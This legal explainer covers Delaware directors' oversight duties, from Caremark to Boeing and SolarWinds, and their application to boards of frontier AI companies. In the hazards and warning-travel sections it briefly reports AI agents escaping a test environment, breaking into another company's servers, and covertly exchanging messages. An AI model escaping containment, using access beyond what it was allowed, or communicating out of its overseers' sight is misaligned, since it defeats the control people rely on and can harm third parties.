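# Board oversight duties and director liability for catastrophic AI risk

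## What a board of directors does, and how AI risk reaches it

A board of directors holds final authority over a company's business. Directors make the company's largest decisions and supervise the managers who make the rest. If directors fail badly enough, a court can order them to pay damages personally. A few companies now train AI models that could contribute to deaths on a large scale, because someone misuses a model or the company loses control of it. The legal duties of these companies' directors come from ordinary company law, most of which judges and legislators developed for businesses with much more mundane risks.

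Much of the American law on directors' duties comes from Delaware. An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs relations between its directors and shareholders, wherever its offices are. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, identifies Delaware as a leading choice.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders put up the money, elect the directors, and vote on a few fundamental matters such as a merger. They can usually vote a director out, but they do not run the business. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives that power to the board, so the company operates "by or under the direction of" its directors. In a large company, officers such as the chief executive and finance chief run the business from day to day under the direction of the board, which appoints them.

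Some directors, called executive or inside directors, are also officers of the company. Outside directors have no management job there and usually have a career somewhere else. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the board of its controlling nonprofit had one executive, the chief executive Sam Altman, and seven independent directors, including a retired general, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Outside directors are meant to check management, but they depend on management for nearly everything they know about the company.

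A board usually meets a handful of times a year. Before each meeting, managers write papers for the directors, such as accounts, forecasts, proposals to approve and perhaps a page or two on risks. *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware Supreme Court judgment about the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, describes a typical example. In July 1980 the company's board received management's yearly revision of a five-year forecast, which projected income growth of about 20% a year and about $195 million in spare cash by 1985. Management also noted a "nagging problem" with unused tax credits. Nothing in the forecast suggested that the company might be sold, but two months later the board agreed to sell it.

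Delaware law accepts this dependence. A board may delegate work to committees of its members. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Directors need to read only what is material to their decision, though *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, adds that they should read it critically. So a director who believes a competent-looking safety report is in a fairly strong legal position even if the report turns out to be wrong.

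### The duties, and how far courts enforce them

Directors owe two fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and act with reasonable diligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves.

The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing, such as steering a contract to a firm the director owns. In Delaware, it also includes obedience to the law. Directors may not have the company break the law to make a profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has compliance policies and that senior managers follow them. The Caremark duty grew from this requirement. It obliges directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level reporting system and to respond to the reports they receive.

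Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors without a conflict of interest acted on good information and in good faith, and will not reopen a decision because it turned out badly. *Smith v. Van Gorkom* shows the limit of that presumption. In September 1980, Trans Union's chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, called a board meeting on a day's notice and told almost nobody why. He had arranged to sell the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the market price was about $38. Van Gorkom had proposed the $55 himself, after working out what a buyer could borrow and repay, but nobody had established what the company was worth. The directors heard a twenty-minute presentation, received no documents, and approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement that evening, though neither he nor any other director had read it. No one alleged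 fraud or self-dealing, and the directors were experienced and knew the company well. The court still found them grossly negligent, which is Delaware's test for a breach of the duty of care, and held them liable to the shareholders.

That result did not remain a practical threat for long. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a law-school text, describes it as the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay for a breach of the duty of care. The price of directors' liability insurance rose sharply, and the legislature responded with section 102(b)(7), which lets a company adopt a charter clause freeing directors from damages for such breaches. These clauses are now standard, and according to the same text, a Delaware court today would probably not impose liability on the same facts even without one.

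If a company has such a clause, a director who was careless about a dangerous AI model, even grossly careless, will probably owe no damages. But the clause cannot excuse disloyalty, so anyone seeking damages from that director has to prove a breach of loyalty. Bad faith counts as such a breach, and in oversight cases it means knowingly failing to do one's duty.

### Whose loss counts

When directors harm a company, the legal claim belongs to the company. Normally the board decides whether the company sues, and it is unlikely to sue its own members. Shareholders can get around this with a derivative suit, which Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) defines as a lawsuit that shareholders bring on the corporation's behalf, often over alleged breaches of directors' duties. Any award goes to the company, as Fortune (2026) noted in an article on SpaceX,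 and the shareholder gains only through owning part of it. The Trans Union case was a class action instead, because those shareholders said that they had lost money themselves by being bought out at too low a price.

Directors owe the duty behind a derivative suit to the company or, in the State of Delaware's slightly wider wording, to "the corporation and its stockholders". They don't owe it to the public. Suppose an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon that injures a thousand people. None of them can bring a derivative suit as a victim, because the directors owed them no fiduciary duty. They may well have other claims, most obviously against the company for negligence. The derivative suit concerns only the company's own loss, which comes from those claims, fines and lost customers. If the weapon caused $20 billion in damage and the company lost $2 billion, the shareholders' case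 would be about the $2 billion.

This is an odd way to protect the public, because it accounts for harm to outsiders only to the extent that the harm also hurts the company. It can still frighten directors, who may have to pay with their own money.

### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system contributes to mass death or to damage on a comparable scale. California put numbers on it in September 2025 with SB 53, a law that also requires the largest developers to publish how they manage such risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the text, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, the model must contribute materially to the harm, and it must do so in one of these ways:

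- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful federal government activity.

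Fifty casualties is a low threshold for "catastrophic", since a bad factory fire could reach it. The single-incident rule, however, narrows the definition by excluding harm that builds up across thousands of small events, however large the total. The definition also seems to have a gap around hacking. If a criminal gang closely directs a model through a cyberattack, that arguably counts as human oversight and takes the attack outside the second item, whereas a model's help with a biological weapon counts however closely a person directs it.

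The legal wording covers two broad kinds of hazard. The first is misuse, where a model makes it easier for someone to build a weapon or break into a computer network. The second is loss of control, where an AI system may do something that its operators never asked for and do not notice in time. This mostly concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using networks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had got out of their closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

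### How a warning travels upward

The engineers and evaluators who test a model see worrying behaviour before directors do. They tell a safety team or a manager, who may tell an executive. The executive decides whether to include it in the papers for the board or one of its committees. Directors learn of the behaviour only if someone at each step recognises that it matters.

Misuse risks fit this system fairly well, because a company can test a model for weapons knowledge before release and consult the directors when it decides whether to release it. Loss of control can begin earlier, inside the company, with a model that is not on the board's agenda because nobody has proposed releasing it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand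 what this meant. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee, the committee of the nonprofit's board that oversees safety across OpenAI, about the earlier failures to contain agents. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work. The committee may have been told privately, but outsiders cannot tell from the public record what the directors knew.

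### The companies

Which law applies, and who can use it, depends on how each company is set up. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a trust with power to elect most of its directors. The sale went ahead in November, according to Parekh (2026, *AI*).

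Elon Musk's xAI merged with the rocket maker SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). It is no longer a separate company, so its directors are SpaceX's directors. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

| Company | Legal form | Place of incorporation | Who chooses the directors | Shares, late 2026 |
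| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | Private; public sale expected in 2027 |
| Anthropic, PBC | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders' company | Public since November |
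| SpaceX (includes SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Texas | Shareholders; Musk has about 84% of the votes | Public since June |

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which incorporated in Delaware as an ordinary corporation in 2015, as Meta did in 2004. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot operate under different company law.

A 2025 Texas statute lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, up to 3% of the shares, before they can bring a derivative suit. SpaceX has adopted the maximum. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), the law professor Mohsen Manesh estimated that a 3% stake would cost roughly $37 billion. According to Fortune, Musk would probably be the only shareholder with enough shares to sue, which would leave the company's directors nearly immune from derivative suits.

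### Three questions for any claim

A plaintiff who wants to hold a director of one of these companies personally liable has to answer three questions, and the case fails if any answer is inadequate.

Where the charter has the standard clause limiting directors' liability, carelessness is seldom enough to make a director liable, so the claimant must usually identify something that loyalty required and the director did not do. Bad faith depends on what the director knew, and directors learn most of what they know from papers that managers chose to write. The plaintiff in a suit over a breach of fiduciary duty that harmed the company is ordinarily a shareholder, which at OpenAI means the Foundation, Microsoft, or the employees and investors who hold the remaining 47%.

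## The Delaware duty of oversight

Delaware's courts took more than forty years to settle what the duty of loyalty requires of directors who supervised the company badly but took nothing for themselves. The rule comes from judgments in 1963, 1996 and 2006. It long seemed almost unusable, until a 2019 case involving an ice cream maker gave shareholders a realistic way to invoke it. None of these cases concerns AI.

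### From suspicion to a reporting system

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could trust their subordinates until something gave them cause for suspicion, and that before then they had no duty to set up "a corporate system of espionage". Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment and employed more than 31,000 people. Its directors met about once a month and left most pricing to managers, some of whom fixed prices with competitors. The company pleaded guilty, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The shareholders pointed out that federal regulators had obtained orders against similar conduct at the company in 1937. The court ruled that those orders did not give the directors cause for suspicion, since the few who knew of them had concluded that the company had done nothing wrong.

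Read literally, this rule rewards ignorance, because a board that hears nothing never has cause for suspicion. William Allen, then chief judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, read it more narrowly in *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark provided health care, some of it paid for by federal programmes, and federal law forbids paying doctors to refer patients under those programmes. Prosecutors regarded the company's research and consulting contracts with doctors as disguised payments for referrals. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors, then agreed to a settlement in which the directors paid nothing and the company promised some reforms, including a board compliance committee.

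Allen had to decide only whether the settlement was fair, but that meant estimating what the shareholders were giving up, which depended on what the directors owed. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without timely information, and that a sensible board would want to qualify for the lighter penalties that federal sentencing guidelines now offered to companies with compliance programmes. Directors therefore had to try in good faith to ensure that the company had a system for reporting important matters to them, including lawbreaking. Allen left the design of the system to their business judgment, and he thought that only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*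 (2019) and many other lawyers' memos repeat the phrase. He approved the settlement because he thought the shareholders' case was weak.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions to the federal government while two men ran an investment fraud through accounts there. It paid some $50 million in fines and penalties, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2006), and shareholders sued fifteen current and former directors. The court upheld the dismissal of the case. AmSouth had a compliance officer, an anti-money-laundering department and a training programme, and the board received reports on all of this. Some employees had not done their jobs, but no warning had reached the directors. With no red flags, the court asked only whether the directors had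 acted "to assure a reasonable information and reporting system exists", as Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) quotes the judgment, and it did not treat the $50 million loss as proof that they had failed to do so.

*Stone* also set out the two ways in which directors can fail:

- **The no-system claim.** The directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls.
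- **The red-flag claim.** The company had a system, but the directors "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", in the court's words as Compliance Week reproduces them. Usually this means that a warning reached them and they knowingly did nothing about it.

Either claim requires bad faith. The shareholder must show that "the directors knew that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations"; showing that they were lazy or slow is not enough. The court also settled that bad faith is a breach of the duty of loyalty, not of a third duty alongside care and loyalty (Gibson Dunn, 2006). As a result, the standard charter clause does not cover oversight claims.

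The duty of oversight requires very little of directors, and breaching it is serious. Directors seldom write down that they know they are neglecting their duty, so a court usually has to infer that knowledge from what they did and failed to do.

### Why board minutes decide so many cases

Under the demand requirement, a shareholder must either ask the board to sue before bringing a derivative suit or persuade the court that asking would be pointless. Shareholders rarely make the demand, because doing so concedes that the board is fit to decide whether to sue.

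*United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021) sets out the current test for when a demand would be pointless. The court asks whether each director gained personally from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone in either position. If the answer is yes for at least half the board, the suit can go ahead without a demand. The court counts the directors in office when the shareholder files the suit, so the suit becomes much harder to bring if most of the directors have left since the failure.

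In an oversight case, the shareholder usually argues that the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Under the standard charter clause, that means arguing that they likely acted in bad faith. The shareholder must therefore make a convincing case about the directors' state of mind before gaining any right to question them under oath or search their emails. The complaint must set out particular facts, such as which report went to which meeting and what the directors did next. If it does, the judge assumes that those facts are true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. A shareholder who survives this stage has therefore not yet proved anything, though defendants often prefer to settle at that point.

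Shareholders get most of the facts for an oversight claim from the company's own files. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect certain books and records, though the legislature narrowed this right in 2025. A shareholder with a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing can usually obtain board minutes and the papers that directors received. If the company has handed over its board records on safety and they show no discussion of it, the judge may infer that the board never discussed it.

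Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm that advises companies, recommended that boards monitor product safety and document the monitoring in a form they can give to shareholders who ask. But a board could keep careful minutes without monitoring safety, and an outsider reading them would find it hard to tell.

### Blue Bell and the no-system claim

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. In 2015 some of it was contaminated with listeria, a bacterium that sickened many people and killed three, and the company recalled all its products, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell stopped production, laid off more than a third of its workforce and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an outside investor's terms. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued the directors over the fall in the value of the shares. H2O's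 casebook entry *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2024) explains that shareholders object to customer deaths because they may reduce future earnings.

Marchand made a records request before suing. According to VanHofwegen's study brief *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the board minutes for that year mentioned none of them. The complaint and the minutes showed the court that the board had no food safety committee and no schedule for discussing food safety. No rule required managers to tell the directors about food safety problems, and the directors heard favourable news about inspections but not the unfavourable news. As far as the minutes show, the directors first discussed listeria in February 2015, after a recall had begun.

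The Court of Chancery still dismissed the suit. According to an account on JD Supra, the board received reports from managers and outsiders on the company's operations, and the judge concluded that it had not "utterly failed" to have a system. The directors defended the dismissal by pointing to the company's sanitation manuals, the outsiders it paid to check its plants, and regular visits from government inspectors.

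In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal of the suit against Blue Bell's directors. Chief Justice Leo Strine accepted that the company nominally complied with food regulations, but thought this was irrelevant. Those regulations govern how a company runs its factories and are not usually addressed to its directors. Compliance showed that managers had a system, but not that the directors had made any effort to find out whether it was working. General reports on operations were not enough either, since a board can hear about sales and new plants for years without learning that there are bacteria in its factories.

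*Marchand* made the no-system claim usable. Before then, nearly every company had escaped the claim, because nearly every board receives reports of some kind. Courts now look for a system aimed at the particular risk if that risk is "intrinsically critical" to the business, a phrase Jones Day quotes from the judgment. Lawyers now mostly say "mission-critical". Food safety is an easy example, because a company that sells only food cannot survive for long if customers do not trust its food to be safe.

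The inference of bad faith favors the shareholder. The records contain no sign that the board monitored the risk, so the judge infers that the board made no effort, and therefore that it did not act in good faith. The judge thus treats a gap in the minutes as evidence of what the directors were thinking. But directors can avoid this inference with little effort. Strine wrote that they have to "try", and a committee with a regular agenda item and a requirement that managers report would probably have been enough.

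Blue Bell pleaded guilty in May 2020 to two misdemeanour counts of distributing adulterated ice cream and was sentenced to pay $17.25 million, according to the Justice Department's *Blue Bell Creameries Ordered To Pay $17.25 Million In Criminal Penalties*. According to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), the shareholders' suit against the directors was to go to a five-day trial in the Court of Chancery on 24 February 2026, the first trial to test the limits of oversight claims. One corporate lawyer told the outlet that a ruling for the shareholders might make Delaware less attractive to companies that could incorporate in Nevada or Texas instead.

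### Boeing

Boeing is the closest of these cases to the situation of a frontier AI company, because a complicated product failed in a way that its makers had partly foreseen and its directors had not asked about. The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the planes crashed within five months. A Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Regulators then grounded the fleet.

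Shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages from Boeing through a records request. From these they pleaded that before the Lion Air crash the board had nothing that deserved to be called oversight of aircraft safety:

- No board committee was responsible for it. The audit committee handled risk in general, and concentrated on financial risk.
- The board did not discuss it regularly. The minutes and agendas concerned production rates, costs and the competition with Airbus.
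- Managers had no standing duty to report on it. They mentioned safety to the directors when they chose to, usually as part of some wider account of operations.
- Employees' safety complaints went to managers, and no channel carried them on to the board.

Boeing had engineers who worked on safety, an internal safety review board and a federal regulator that certified its aircraft. Morgan Zurn, the Court of Chancery judge who heard the case, treated these much as the Delaware Supreme Court had treated Blue Bell's hygiene manuals. Boeing's safety measures operated below board level, and the board had not arranged to receive reports on them.

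The complaint then covered the directors' conduct in the nineteen weeks between the crashes. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told them that the aircraft was safe. In November the press reported that Boeing had not told airlines and pilots about the new software. The board first met about the crash on 23 November, more than three weeks after it happened, in an optional telephone call. It discussed the crash again at its regular December meeting. In February 2019 the directors considered their own investigation but decided to postpone it until the regulators had finished. The second aircraft crashed a few weeks later. In Zurn's account, the board had treated the first crash as an anomaly, a publicity problem and a litigation risk, and had accepted managers' assurances without testing them.

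In September 2021 Zurn allowed both claims to proceed. The lack of any oversight system before the Lion Air crash supported the no-system claim, as in *Marchand*. The crash was a red flag, and the directors' response to it supported the claim that they ignored red flags. The legal writer Reynolds summarized the accusation as directors "insulating themselves" from safety problems and then ignoring the warnings.

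When such complaints fail, it is usually because they do not show bad faith. Here, Zurn found bad faith in the directors' own statements. After the second crash, one director, David Calhoun, told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. On the facts pleaded, neither statement was true. A director who falsely claims that the board took such steps presumably knows that it should have taken them.

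Boeing's directors settled before trial, and Zurn approved the settlement on 23 February 2022. The hearing transcript, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), records an unusually frank discussion of the reasons. The directors' insurers would pay Boeing $237.5 million, which Zurn called the largest recovery in a Delaware Caremark case. Joel Friedlander, a lawyer for the shareholders, told her that Boeing put its economic harm at more than $20 billion and that the insurance came to $550 million. No individual director had money on that scale, so the insurance was the obvious source of recovery.

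Friedlander thought it would have been "very difficult" to prove that the directors' bad faith before the Lion Air crash had caused the loss, since that meant proving that a proper safety system would have stopped Boeing from building and selling the aircraft as it did. He considered the claim about the months between the crashes stronger but worth far less. Grounding the fleet after the first crash would have prevented the second, but Boeing would still have had to pay for the first crash and for fixing every aircraft.

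The shareholders still did not fully control the suit after winning the right to go to trial. Friedlander had no doubt that without a settlement the board would have appointed a special litigation committee, a small group of directors with the power to investigate the claim and take it over. That would have paused the suit while legal costs reduced the insurance money available.

Boeing also accepted governance changes that a court could not have ordered after a trial. It agreed to appoint a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, to have at least three directors with such experience, and to separate the chief executive and chair roles. Its chief aerospace safety officer would report to the full board at least twice a year. Boeing had to run a new ombudsperson programme for five years and keep the other measures in place for at least four.

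Two of the more than 96,000 shareholders who received notice by post objected. Both wanted the directors to pay something themselves. Zurn found this understandable, given how many people had died, but answered that "the directors have not been held liable". Her 2021 decision had taken the complaint's allegations as true without testing them. *Boeing* is therefore good authority on what a shareholder must plead, but much weaker authority on what a court would find after hearing the directors' side.

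### When the warning reaches the board

Two other Court of Chancery decisions show how the red-flag claim works when the board did have a reporting system. In *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019), Clovis was a small drug developer with no product on the market and high hopes for one lung cancer drug. The rules of its clinical trial allowed managers to count a tumour's response only after a further scan had confirmed it. Managers also counted unconfirmed responses, which made the drug look better than it was. The board knew the rules and received reports that, according to the shareholders, showed managers were breaking them. The judge let the claim proceed. He thought a board must supervise more rigorously where outside regulation governs a mission-critical part of the business, and Clovis depended almost entirely on this drug.

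*Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou* (2020) involved AmerisourceBergen, a large drug distributor. One of its subsidiaries pooled the small surplus left in vials of cancer drugs and sold it in syringes filled in unsterile conditions. Warnings reached the board over several years, though none described the whole problem. A law firm had reported gaps in the company's compliance system. A former executive had brought a whistleblower suit, which the company mentioned in public filings that the directors signed. Federal prosecutors had sent the subsidiary a subpoena. The judge declined to dismiss the case, finding it reasonable to infer that the directors had known of these red flags and consciously done nothing.

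Oversight in both cases depends on someone reporting warnings to the board. *In re McDonald's* (2023) concerned the officers who are supposed to do this. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing colleagues himself. The judge, Travis Laster, held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. An officer's duty normally covers only that officer's own area, where the officer must make a good-faith effort to gather information and must deal with red flags or report them upward. As with directors, liability requires bad faith.

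At an AI company, this duty would most naturally apply to an officer in charge of safety or security who knowingly keeps a serious test result from the chief executive and the board. A lower-ranking engineer would probably not owe it, because Laster was writing about officers. In *McDonald's* itself, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors a few weeks later because they had responded to the warnings. The claim against Fairhurst then failed too, because the board was no longer conflicted and could decide whether to sue him.

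### Two invented boards

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have training frontier models as their only business. Both are Delaware corporations with the standard charter clause. Someone uses a model from each to help release a pathogen, and each company loses $2 billion from claims and lost customers.

Alder's board has never discussed model safety. It has no committee for the subject, and its minutes concern revenue, computer chips and hiring. These facts support a no-system claim closely resembling the one in Blue Bell. Alder may well have a capable safety team and a published safety policy, but its directors could not rely on these unless they had arranged to hear whether they worked. Blue Bell's directors could not rely on sanitation manuals for the same reason. A shareholder with the minutes would have a good chance of defeating a motion to dismiss if the court treats the misuse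 of models as mission-critical and accepts the contested view that the duty extends to dangers that no law forbids. The claim would be weaker against the board of a company like Alphabet, where AI models are one business among several.

At trial, Alder's directors would be in a better position. The shareholder would have to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and would also face Friedlander's difficulty over causation. Even if the board had asked about biological misuse, it might have heard a reassuring presentation and approved the model's release.

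Birch's directors receive a safety report every quarter and do not read it. The no-system claim fails because the system exists and reaches the board. That leaves the red-flag claim, whose strength depends on what the unread reports contain. If they were reassuring, the claim is very weak, since directors who had read them would have done the same thing. If the third report warned that testers had obtained usable instructions for making a pathogen, the claim may be stronger than any against Alder. A judge would probably infer at the outset that the directors knew what was in their own board papers, and to rebut that inference they would have to say that they had not opened them.

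Not having read the reports is an awkward defence. Failing to read one report is carelessness, which the charter's exculpation clause covers, but leaving a year of reports unread while knowing what they were for looks very much like consciously failing to monitor. The directors also could not easily claim the Delaware Code's protection for directors who rely on reports in good faith, because they never relied on these.

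The shareholder would have trouble finding out whether Birch's directors had actually reviewed the quarterly reports. The minutes probably record that the board "received and reviewed" each one, and a records request seldom produces evidence to the contrary. If the reports contained no warning, the court would probably dismiss the suit against Birch's directors, even though they knew no more about their company's models than Alder's directors knew about theirs.

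## Whether the duty covers dangers that no law forbids

Delaware judges have let shareholders sue over a board's failure to supervise whether its company obeys the law. But as of 2022, no Delaware court had imposed liability solely for failing to supervise business risk, which is the chance that a lawful activity turns out badly.

The main legal obstacle to a claim against the directors of a frontier AI company is that the oversight duty may not cover dangers that no law forbids. Blue Bell's listeria contamination violated food safety law, but Alder, the invented company whose board never discussed model safety, may not have broken any law. Before 2026 no American state had a law in force on the safety of frontier models, and a model can be very dangerous even if everyone who built it obeyed the law.

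### Citigroup

By late 2007 Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. Some of it came from securities that the bank had sold with a promise to buy them back at the original price. When borrowers defaulted, Citigroup bore the losses, and in January 2008 it announced a write-down of $18.1 billion for a single quarter. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that they had ignored red flags. William Chandler, then the chief judge of the Court of Chancery, dismissed the oversight claim in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009).

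The red flags were mostly public news, such as the economist Paul Krugman's 2005 warning about a housing bubble, the bankruptcy of a subprime lender and cuts in credit ratings. Chandler thought these showed a worsening market, not wrongdoing by anyone at Citigroup. The bank's board also had a risk committee, which met twelve times in 2007.

He dismissed the claim mainly because judges are bad at assessing risk in hindsight. Companies earn returns by taking risks. A huge loss may result from a foolish decision or from a sensible one followed by bad luck, and a judge who already knows about the loss will tend to think it was predictable.

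The same difficulty would arise after an AI disaster. Suppose directors approve a model on advice that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand, and the catastrophe happens. The estimate was probably too low, but that is mainly evidence against whoever made it, and directors may rely in good faith on experts. Chandler refused to hold the financial experts on Citigroup's risk committee to a higher standard, so a computer scientist on an AI company's board would probably face the same test as the other directors. However, what a director actually understands can be evidence of bad faith.

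Chandler did accept that a claim about business risk might succeed on some set of facts, and he wrote that a director who consciously disregards "an obligation to be reasonably informed about the business and its risks" acts in bad faith. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) says the ruling both announced a duty to oversee business performance and ended it. The firm had represented defendants in the case, but its reading seems fair.

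### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds case is closer to AI because criminals used the company's product, network management software, to harm other people. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to its main program, Orion, which had access to customers' networks. The attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. These facts are the shareholders' allegations, as described in the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022).

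The directors had done very little. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity. One heard a briefing from managers in February 2019 and noted a possible follow-up for the next January, which nobody scheduled. The full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's initial public offering and the discovery of the attack. For at least two years the company used the password "solarwinds123". An outsider warned its technical staff about this, but the shareholders did not allege that anyone told the directors.

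The judge, Sam Glasscock, dismissed the suit. He found no credible allegation that SolarWinds had violated positive law, meaning statutes and binding regulations. The shareholders pointed to guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of public companies, but it covered what companies disclose about cybersecurity, not how they manage it. The New York Stock Exchange's cybersecurity guide was not binding. The two committees were real, working committees, so the company had a reporting system, though a poor one. A prudent board would have asked them for a report. Failing to ask was careless, but the company's charter protected directors from damages for carelessness.

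Glasscock avoided deciding whether the duty of oversight covers business risk. He could imagine liability in "an extreme hypothetical" but did not describe one. He also doubted whether a crime by outsiders is connected closely enough to the board. Another judge had dismissed a similar suit over a hack at the hotel company Marriott in 2021, partly because Marriott was the victim of the crime rather than the perpetrator. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld Glasscock's dismissal for his reasons in a short order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), so it did not settle these questions either.

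The doubt about whether the duty covers outsiders' crimes matters more for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the developer can argue that it is in the same position as SolarWinds, whose product criminals exploited. That argument is much less convincing if the company's own AI agents escape a test and do the damage themselves.

### The argument for coverage

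Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post on the school's website, argues that some boards already face exposure under *Caremark*. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes its own code or training methods so that later versions are better at making further changes, with little human approval along the way. A version of the argument that covers AI safety generally has three steps:

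1. Safety is central to the business of a frontier AI company.
2. *Marchand*, the Blue Bell case, turned on how central the risk was to the company.
3. So the directors of a frontier AI company must make a good-faith effort to monitor AI safety at board level.

Safety is fairly clearly central to OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI. The comparison with Blue Bell is imperfect because the ice cream maker's victims were its customers, and people stop buying ice cream that might kill them. Someone who uses a model to write software might keep using it after a stranger has used it to make a weapon. But lawsuits and regulators could put the developer out of business.

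Alphabet's directors could reply that AI models are only one of the company's businesses. The Stanford author answers that if a self-improving system underlies all of a company's products, its failure would spread to all of them. Whether it would spread depends on how the company is built, and search advertising might survive the withdrawal of a new model quite well.

Shareholders need to show more than that a risk is central to win. Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity was "mission critical" for companies like SolarWinds, but the shareholders still lost.

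The claim about *Marchand* is harder to assess. In its favour, the court gave Blue Bell's directors no credit for the company's nominal compliance with food regulations. But Glasscock read *Marchand* as a case about directors who failed to monitor compliance with food safety law. The case fits both readings because Blue Bell's central risk was also regulated. The Stanford author concedes that *Marchand* involved immediate physical danger and established regulation, that Delaware courts have not automatically extended it to software, and that no court has yet applied it to the safety of self-improving AI.

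A better argument for coverage comes from *Citigroup* itself. Chandler's worry about hindsight applies when a judge must decide whether directors took too much risk, but much less when the directors never arranged to hear about the risk, because the judge can establish that without deciding how dangerous the model was. Citigroup had a risk committee that met almost monthly, so Chandler did not have to consider a board with no system for monitoring risk. A Delaware court could therefore allow a no-system claim against Alder's directors and still refuse to second-guess a board that had looked at the danger and accepted it. No court has yet done so, but such a ruling would fit Chandler's remark about the obligation to be informed.

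Even if the argument succeeds, directors would have to do very little to meet the duty. SolarWinds had two committees with cybersecurity in their written remits and one briefing in 26 months, and Glasscock did not find that its directors had utterly failed to set up a system. An AI company could do as much with little effort. The Stanford author wants far more, including logs that nobody can alter and human approval before a system changes itself. But the author accepts that the standards behind these proposals are voluntary and that the lack of any one control does not prove a systematic failure.

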